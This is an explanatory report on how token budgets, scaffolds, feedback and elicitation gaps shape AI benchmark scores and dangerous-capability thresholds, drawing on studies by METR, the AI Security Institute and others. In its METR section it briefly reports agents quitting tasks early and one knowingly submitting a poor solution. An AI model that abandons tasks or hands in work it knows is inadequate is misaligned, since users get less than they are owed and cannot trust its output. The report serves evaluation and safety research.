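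The oracle knows in advance which problems the model can solve and how many tokens each will take, so no real test-taker could match it. With only five runs at each level, it also benefits from picking problems the model got right by luck. An equal split is a fairer comparison. With 80% of their usual tokens, at least three of the six models would have done better by dividing the budget equally than they did with their own choices.

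Models often used too much of their budget on the problems that came first. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budget levels, even though the problems were in random order. The long prompt wasn't the main cause. When two models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average.

The agents' mistakes changed with the budget. Under the tight limit, four of the six agents missed solvable problems mostly because they had spent the budget on others. Under the looser limit, four missed them mostly because they stopped after partial progress, though they had solved the same problems when given each one alone. A rule that forced agents to try every problem before returning to any raised the programming scores of all three models tested. It lowered the mathematics scores of two, perhaps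 because a brief attempt at a proof gives less useful feedback than a failed program.

General capability didn't predict this skill. Wang and colleagues compared models on an index that combines more than fifty benchmarks. The share of achievable answers missed differed by 10 to 21 percentage points between models with similar index scores, and by 12 to 19 points between models further apart. On mathematics without tools at the tight limit, the model with the highest index score, GPT-5.5, missed the largest share, 44%. The comparison covers only ten pairs of models, though, from a fairly narrow range of capability. GPT-5.5 also normally writes so little on these problems that an equal split of the token limit would have given it 38 tokens for each.

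### Are tokens like seconds?

The comparison with extra time works well for unfinished work. A high-effort run that is cut off is like a student stopped halfway through a good solution, and the score understates what either would have done with longer. Models that stop after partial progress are like Gonthier's untimed students who seem to have given up on the last question. Models in R³-Bench have to pace themselves within a shared budget, as A, B and C had to on the 20-question test.

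A gpt-oss model on low effort may finish every question within its budget and still score lower than it could on high effort, just as finishing didn't rule out a loss in Gonthier's experiment. Counting the runs that hit the limit would miss this loss.

Tokens are also a poor substitute for seconds because, unlike seconds, they vary between models. One model's token may cover more text than another's, and a large model does far more computation per token than a small one. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model's response time depends heavily on the hardware, the network and how many requests the computer handles together, none of which reflects ability. They suggest measuring the computation or the number of reasoning tokens instead, but warn that these partly reflect choices by developers and users.

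A countdown may also make people anxious, and no equivalent effect has been established in models. Models can react to instructions about limits, as Qwen3-14B did slightly, but none of these experiments showed a reaction that works like human anxiety.

Removing written reasoning altogether takes away more than time. A student who can't write may still think through several steps, and another minute might help, but extra time can't add a step to a model's single forward pass. The first reasoning tokens lift that limit, and later ones allow further steps. Allowing a trace is therefore closer to giving a student rough paper than to giving them extra time. Even that comparison understates the change, since people can remember intermediate results without paper. Scores don't necessarily reflect this difference in kind. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, for example, rises about as much over the first 512 tokens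 as over the next 1,536.

Copying is another difference. A person who repeats a test remembers it, whereas a model can attempt the same question thousands of times with no memory of earlier tries. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used up to 2,500 attempts per question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

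$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 2,500 make it almost certain. This calculation requires the success rate on each question, not just the average. If a model succeeds 2% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, its average is also 1%, but even 2,500 attempts at each question will solve only about half of them. Repeated attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer, or who can try each answer and tolerate the failures.

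Some measurements are easier because a model can be copied. An evaluator can stop the same reasoning trace at many points, run the same question at every effort setting, and report the model's performance across all of them instead of at one.

### Why a score needs a theory of capability

Even a full curve leaves open what ability it measures. Jo and Wilson argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, so evaluators should define "capability" before interpreting the score. Averaging correct answers assumes a theory in which every question is equally informative and errors are random. Other theories weight questions by difficulty or treat capability as a set of separate skills.

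In a simple skill-based theory, a model answers correctly with probability $1-s$ if it has every skill a question needs, and with probability $g$ otherwise, where $s$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose a test has 50 questions that need only recall and 50 that also need several steps of working. A model has both skills when it can write out its reasoning, but only recall when it can't. If $s$ is 10% and $g$ is 25%, its expected score is 57.5% without written reasoning and 90% with it.

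Going by the average, this is one ability that grows by 32.5 points. Under the skill theory, recall stayed the same and multi-step working was absent without CoT, although the model guessed a quarter of the multi-step answers correctly. The skill theory is more useful for judging what the model could work out without written reasoning, but it depends on having correctly identified which skills each question needs.

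Jo and Wilson show with real data that this choice matters. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and estimated several skills from the same answers in two ways. One method gave much higher estimates of social reasoning than the other, because it allowed for failures on some tasks to come from a lack of world knowledge. The study held the use of reasoning fixed, so it doesn't test how the choice of theory would affect a comparison between no-CoT and written-reasoning scores.

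They also argue that test theory developed for humans wrongly treats a model's errors as random noise. Wording, settings and earlier conversation can shift a model's scores systematically, and averaging more questions in the same format won't remove the shift. To address this, they propose an "Evaluation Card" that records what a higher score means, which conditions the evaluator held fixed and whether the conclusion still holds under another plausible theory.

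Some developers would reply that a benchmark is a quick tool for comparing versions of a model. That is reasonable if nobody uses the score for anything else, but people also use it to make safety decisions. Others care only whether a score predicts real-world outcomes. This is a better objection, because a theory of ability that predicts harm badly is of little use. Jo and Wilson accept that real outcomes come first, but argue that a theory still helps to clarify what a score predicts and where it might fail.

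Trace length shows why the theory has to be explicit. Xu and colleagues use nearly the same equation for it as Jo and Wilson, and both groups derive it from van der Linden. When a model writes more than its rivals, Xu and colleagues give it a higher estimate of ability, while Jo and Wilson give it a higher estimate of "deliberation propensity", a tendency to use computation that may be unrelated to how well the model reasons.

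## What do tools, scaffolds and larger budgets add?

A reasoning trace lets a model do more with the information it already has. Tools can bring in new information, such as the contents of a file or the error message from a failed program. They also make runs much longer, so the score also depends on how the scaffold handles the model's memory and repeated attempts.

### One agent run

Suppose a library's computer system charges late fees for some books that were returned on time, and a model has to fix the program. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and general instructions. The model writes a short plan, then a command that searches the code for "late fee". The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to work out that the program wrongly counts days when the library is closed. The model edits the code, tests it on an example and gets the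 right fee.

By now the run has nearly filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The scaffold prompts the model to summarise its work and replaces the older messages with the summary, a step called compaction. The model then submits its fix. The scaffold runs some hidden tests and reports that the answer is wrong. The model finds that the program also mishandles books due on 29 February, corrects this and resubmits, and the tests pass.

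The model chose the search, interpreted the output, wrote the summary and found both mistakes. Whoever built the scaffold let the model run commands and decided when it had to summarise, how often it could submit and whether to tell it when a submission failed. If the scaffold had allowed only one submission, the model would have scored zero for equally good work up to that point.

Part of the result depends on how the model and scaffold work together. The model wrote the summary of its earlier work, but the scaffold determined when it did so and what it could still see afterwards. If the summary leaves out a failed fix, the model may try that fix again. A tester can measure what a scaffold adds by testing the same model with different scaffolds, but the measured effect may hold only for that model.

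### What the scaffold lets the model remember

A recent dispute over the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 was mostly about memory. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

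OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison on a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results under two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations.

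| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapted setup at the lowest effort setting than with the standard setup at any setting. The standard runs also cost more. At maximum effort, ARC Prize paid $26,098 for a score of 62.7% with the standard setup and $17,332 for 98.6% with the adapted one. A smaller budget therefore does not explain the standard setup's lower score.

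The gap persisted in the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize gave the same defence when OpenAI published its July results. But an identical interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a setup that discards it may handicap them more than a model with different training. The adapted setup avoids this handicap, but each company's model then gets different help. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

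Without the labels, readers can easily compare scores from different setups by mistake. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, which looks like a gain of 92 points in two months. On the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the higher score. But the 62.7% measures how well the model plays when it can't keep its reasoning, so it isn't the model's "real" score either.

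### Testing the effect of a larger budget

Even a scaffold with good memory will miss solutions if it stops the model too early. In the AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by giving models far more tokens than usual.

Its main experiment used six models from May 2025 to March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The researchers also reused the Institute's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and the other with five. The newest model in those tests was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. All these models are now some way behind the best, but they span enough time to show a trend.

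| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Carry out jobs through a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve real software engineering problems | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Respond to clinical questions | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
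| Cyber CTFs | Break into small practice systems to find a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

Every model in the main experiment used ReAct, a simple scaffold that has the model act, see the result and act again in a loop. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the models' only tool was a way to submit answers. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older messages with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if another model judged three submissions in a row equivalent.

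McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, called oracle feedback, it was told whether its answer was correct, and the run ended after a correct answer. On HealthBench, where answers can be partly right, it received a score instead. The two cybersecurity tests used only oracle feedback.

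The researchers turned these runs into a curve of performance against tokens:

$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t)$$

For most benchmarks, $s_i$ is 1 if any submission in run $i$ was correct and 0 if none was. $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the budget $t$ is at least $\kappa_i$ and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{agg}}$ is the average over all $N$ runs.

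Suppose a model tries a task five times. It finds the answer after 400,000 tokens in one run, 2 million in another and 6 million in a third, and the other two runs fail. Its success rate is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens per run, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. A test that stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report only the 20%.

This scoring is generous to the model because a run counts as a success even if the model had no feedback and later replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in those runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

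The curve may also be too low at small budgets. Its values there show how far a long run had got by that point, and Carlon and colleagues found that runs meant to be short can do better than long ones cut off early.

### Where more tokens helped

McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at each benchmark's usual budget with performance at their own cap. Some published tests limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the researchers estimated the equivalent number of tokens from their own runs. Where published budgets varied, they used the largest.

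| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

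The last column is a rough calculation from the other three, and assumes that each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points. On TerminalBench, the model gained little beyond the usual budget, but the cap was only 1.4 times that budget. Relative to the size of the increase, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, over 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing.

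The two largest gains varied widely between models, by ±10.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam and ±11.0 on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so each is worth over 8 points and the average gain is less than 1.5 problems. A gain is believable, since harder mathematics gives a model more to try, but its size could easily change with a different set of 12 problems.

All ten models were still improving on the Cyber CTFs when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with the rate of growth over the last doubling of the budget:

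$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the model's performance, and a model counts as still improving if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. This is a low threshold, requiring a gain of only 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 runs, so two runs that first succeeded in the second half of the budget would be enough. The result establishes that 50 million tokens was too few to find these models' limits, but some models may have been close to theirs.

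On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early, probably because it couldn't get past the next steps of the attack. Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack's steps.

### What newer models do with the tokens

A newer model could score higher because it solves tasks that older ones couldn't, uses fewer tokens and so finishes within the budget, or succeeds more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, which excludes a single lucky success. They measure efficiency by the number of output tokens the model needs for a task within its reach, and reliability by the share of runs in which it succeeds.

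The researchers estimated how reach, reliability and efficiency changed across model generations on six of the benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reach grew on all six, most on FrontierMath and the Cyber CTFs. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models can solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so this comparison could hide improvements in efficiency. The researchers repeated it using only tasks that every model could solve and found much the same pattern.

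A fixed token budget can become more of a problem as models become able to solve new tasks, because some of those tasks can be solved only with many tokens. If the gains had come mainly from efficiency, newer models would need fewer tokens and a fixed budget would become less of a problem. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. A small fixed budget would therefore understate the newer models' abilities more and make progress look slower than it was. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just six models and 12 problems.

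### Why it helps to learn that an answer is wrong

Repeated submissions raised performance on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, even without feedback. The gain in this table is the success rate after all submissions minus the rate on the first.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
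| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It probably helped by telling models when an answer was wrong, which kept them from settling on it. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 2% because it ran out of tokens. Successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions on both benchmarks, which fits the explanation that feedback prolonged the search rather than speeding it up.

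Another attempt also takes little compute on Humanity's Last Exam, because the answers are short. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions there to get 90% of the total gain, compared with three on FrontierMath.

Some of the gain comes from the tester's feedback, as in an answer-until-correct test for people. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions so that a model couldn't simply work through the options, but it could still rule out plausible short answers one at a time. Without feedback, a model might produce the same list of answers but have no way to tell which was right.

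Whether the higher score is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. Someone who asks a model a difficult question in an obscure field often has no comparable way to check the answer, so a score with oracle feedback overstates how much they could get from the model.

On HealthBench, repeated submissions raised the success rate by about 14 points on average, but a larger budget raised the average score by only 0.3. These results are compatible because models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within three submissions, which could probably fit into the usual 16,000 tokens. The measures also differ, since the success rate counts any answer above a middling score as a success, while the average uses the scores themselves.

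### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can spend them on one run or split them between ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches by reanalysing their existing runs. They counted the ten short runs as a success if at least one succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
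| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a model can reach an answer quickly and a new run may produce a different one. On the other three, a model has to explore files or test ideas before it can make progress, so splitting the budget into ten runs helps only when each run has enough tokens for this.

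On HealthBench, giving a single run more tokens added almost nothing to the score, but taking the best answer from ten separate runs added 28 points. A score that stays flat as the token budget grows is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit. The gain from repeated runs does depend on someone being able to pick the best of the ten answers.

### The same models with different scaffolds

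McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold throughout the main experiment. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, kept the tasks fixed and varied the scaffold. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each.

Each model used three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a simple loop. In the second, which Starace calls planner-actor-rater, one copy of the model divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third checks progress and can request changes. In the third scaffold, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

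This table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in the software connecting the scaffold to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

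Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% at Level 2 with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gain of 28 points. The same change raised GPT-5.5's score by less than 2 points, so how much planner-actor-rater adds depends heavily on the model.

The 28-point gap is also uncertain. When Starace counted the faulty runs as wrong answers, the gap for Opus halved to 14 points. That treatment is too harsh, because the model didn't cause the fault. But the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, so excluding those runs may remove some of the questions that needed the most searching, which could well be harder than average.

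More seriously, the scaffolds didn't all provide the same tools. ReAct came with a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the tools and the scaffold's structure. For Opus, the two scaffolds that shared tools had nearly identical estimated effects, so its large gain over ReAct could come mostly from better tools.

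Structure made a difference for some models with the same tools. Gemini got 86.0% of Level 2 questions right with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater. Haiku, by contrast, did worst with planner-then-executor at Level 1, where its accuracy was 22.6%, clearly below both alternatives. A weak planner may do worse when it has to commit to a plan before seeing any results, but the study didn't test this.

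Scaffolds that made more tool calls didn't get better results. At Level 2, models averaged 22.0 tool calls with ReAct, 8.8 with planner-actor-rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed during a run, models reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The most accurate combination at Level 2, Gemini with planner-then-executor, was also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

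Starace turned off the models' reasoning in every run to save money. This keeps the comparison between scaffolds fair, but a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons before acting.

### When the scaffold makes little difference

Companies put a lot of work into the scaffolds they sell to programmers, so a test with a simple scaffold might miss much of what a model can do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two such products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both come with much more elaborate instructions than METR's own scaffolds, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

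METR had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and of GPT-5 with a scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one. METR repeated the measurements with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5.

To see how much the results depended on chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its data and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex may be slightly better or worse than the scaffolds they were compared with, but METR found no sign of a large improvement.

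The token budget doesn't seem to explain this. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task, and its results with Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by that point. METR quadrupled the budget to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

Some of the failures suggest that the products were poorly suited to these tests. People normally work alongside the products and correct them, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as instructions not to give up early, could moderately improve the results.

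METR's own scaffolds also had an advantage, because METR compared each product with the scaffold that seems to work better for that model. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better with Triframe.

METR (2024) got a similar result in an older experiment that compared several versions of GPT-4 as agents, from the raw model to later releases with more training. According to PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4, finding significant capability gains*, OpenAI's additional training raised performance by 26 percentage points, while METR's work on prompts and tools produced smaller gains that weren't statistically significant.

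Other estimates from that period are much higher. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues, who found in 2023 that some improvements made after a model's initial training, including scaffolds, were worth as much as 10 to 100 times more training computation. They put a scaffold called Language Agent Tree Search at about tenfold. But METR couldn't use Tree Search in its 2024 experiment, because the scaffold relies on the agent submitting several answers and getting feedback on each. So at least part of its advantage may come from that feedback, which a tester could also give to a simple loop.

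This may also explain much of the disagreement between the scaffold comparisons. METR's scaffolds all let the model run commands, see the results and keep working, and rearranging the steps around those abilities changed little. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard setup removed something the model depended on, and the score fell by more than a third. Opus's 3-point gap at Level 1 of GAIA suggests that scaffolds also matter little when a task is easy for the model. The results for Haiku and Gemini fit this explanation less well, since each model had the same tools in two scaffolds but did much better with one of them.

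The choice of scaffold may matter less when the goal is only to rank models. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga that tested 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks. In that study, changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the systems fairly stable.

### Do newer models need less help?

Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this was true at Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where it was 26 for Haiku and 28 for Opus. A stronger model may need no help with easy questions but make better use of good tools on hard ones, while Haiku may fail the hard questions even with help.

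McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget between separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, mainly because they got more right the first time. On HealthBench, they gained somewhat more from repeated submissions than older models did.

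Newer models seem to benefit less from fresh starts and second tries, but they can make better use of a long run. They still score much lower when the setup discards their reasoning. The gap between ARC Prize's two setups was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It narrowed because the newer model did better on the standard setup, while its score on the adapted one had almost no room to rise. The gap could widen again on a harder set of games.

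Since nobody can yet predict which models will be sensitive to which scaffold, Starace recommends running at least one alternative. If the two scores differ widely, the first reflects the scaffold as much as the model. Even if they agree, both scaffolds may lack something the model needs, as would have happened with two setups that both discarded Astra's reasoning.

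## How do elicitation gaps bias estimates of risk?

An elicitation gap, where a test leaves out something the model needs, usually makes the score too low. Adding more questions reduces chance errors, which fall on both sides of the true value, but it doesn't reduce this bias.

When a model fails a test, that shows only that the test didn't draw out the ability. A success shows more, but it is still limited evidence because test tasks only stand in for real ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set. Real attacks aren't drawn from the set, so the score may not predict how well the model would carry one out.

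### One score, several gaps

Someone who wants to cause harm with a model can choose whichever prompts, tools and scaffold work best. If they could also copy the tester's condition, they can do at least as well as the test did. For an actor $a$ with a stated budget,

$$C_a=\max_{k\in K_a} p_k,\qquad G_a=C_a-p_t$$

Here $K_a$ is the set of conditions the actor could set up, $p_k$ is the model's success rate under condition $k$, $C_a$ is the best rate the actor could get, $p_t$ is the success rate in the test, and $G_a$ is the elicitation gap. The gap can't be negative if the actor could reproduce the test, but it can be if the tester had something the actor lacks, such as a program that checks every answer. A negative gap means the test overstates the risk. The formula assumes that the actor finds the best condition, so its estimate is cautious.

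Suppose a developer's rule requires stronger safeguards for any model that would enable a five-person criminal group with $10,000, two months and published scaffolds to complete at least 50% of a set of intrusion tasks. With a new model, the group would complete 60%. The developer tests the model with a simple scaffold and a small token budget, and it scores 42%. Because of this 18-point elicitation gap, the developer wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold.

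If the test has 100 tasks, the score will reach 50% or more by chance about one time in 15. With 1,000 tasks this will almost never happen, so a bigger test only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

The gap between the 42% test result and real-world success is different for other actors. An intelligence agency might reach 75% with the model, a gap of 33 points, while a novice might reach only 35%, so the test would overstate the risk by 7 points. A rule based on "a 50% success rate" therefore needs to specify the actor and the budget to settle which number counts. The choice of actor can matter in practice. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, though less clearly than earlier models had, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

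### What a safety margin costs

A developer who knows that its tests underestimate capability can add a safety margin by requiring safeguards at a score below the real threshold. With a margin of 10 points, the developer would act at 40% instead of 50%, so the model that scored 42% would trigger safeguards. The margin would also trigger safeguards for some harmless models.

Suppose the developer tests 90 models. The criminal group would get 15 of them to reach 25%, another 15 to reach 35%, and so on in steps of ten points up to 75%, so half of the models would be above the 50% threshold. At each level, the gap is 0 points for five models, 10 points for five and 20 points for five.

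| Safety margin | Developer acts at a score of | Dangerous models missed, of 45 | False alarms, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 10 points | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| 20 points | 30% | 0 | 15 |

The average gap is 10 points, so a 10-point margin removes the average bias. A developer using this margin still misjudges ten models, because some have larger gaps than others. If every model had a gap of exactly 10 points, the developer would misjudge none. A developer can therefore reduce both kinds of error by making its gaps more uniform, for instance by putting similar effort into eliciting each model's capabilities.

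Raising the margin from 10 points to 20 catches five more dangerous models and causes ten more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than twice as bad as restricting a harmless one. For weapons of mass destruction, most people would probably accept many more false alarms for each dangerous model caught. But if nearly all the models near the threshold were harmless, the same margin would produce mostly false alarms.

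Anthropic made a similar trade-off between misses and false alarms, though for single requests rather than a capability score, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters on Fable 5.1, the public version, and said that they would block some harmless requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and none is about cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which an earlier, less precise set of cyber filters intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true reduction could be noticeably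 larger or smaller than 5.1 points.

To decide how large a margin to use, a developer can retest a few models with much stronger elicitation and see how far their scores rise. The margin may still be too small, because the developer can only test with the elicitation methods it knows.

### When the gap grows with each generation

A gap that stays the same size lowers every score equally and leaves the trend intact. If the gap grows, the test also understates how fast models are improving. Let $n$ be the generation of a model, and suppose that both its capability and the gap rise steadily:

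$$C_n = c + dn,\qquad G_n = g + hn,\qquad S_n = C_n - G_n = (c-g) + (d-h)n$$

Capability rises by $d$ points per generation, but the score $S_n$ rises by only $d-h$. In this example, $d$ is 15 and $h$ is 6, and the third model is the one that scored 42%.

| Generation | Success in the group's hands | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 6 |
| 2 | 45% | 33% | 12 |
| 3 | 60% | 42% | 18 |
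| 4 | 75% | 51% | 24 |

The third model crosses the 50% threshold, but test scores don't show this until the fourth. A forecaster who extended the trend in scores from the first two generations would have correctly predicted the third model's score of 42%, so a developer could forecast scores perfectly and still recognize the crossing a generation late. Adding a fixed margin doesn't solve the problem either. If the developer measured the 6-point gap in the first generation and added 6 points to every later score, it would estimate the third model at 48%, still below the threshold.

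Some evidence suggests that elicitation gaps grow with newer models. In the AI Security Institute's tests with large token budgets, later models kept improving on hard mathematics as they used more tokens, while the oldest levelled off. When Anthropic tested models on the card game Slay the Spire, letting them keep notes in files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test without such files would underestimate the newer model's ability by more.

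Other evidence suggests that the gap may be shrinking. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with a scaffold that gave them extra tools, but Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots with a minimal scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart think that future models may depend less on scaffolds because developers will train them directly for long tasks, though they call this very uncertain. If the gap shrinks, a fixed test exaggerates progress, because part of the rise in scores comes from abilities that earlier models already had but the test missed. Whether the gap is growing probably depends on the task, so a developer would have to measure it again for each generation of models.

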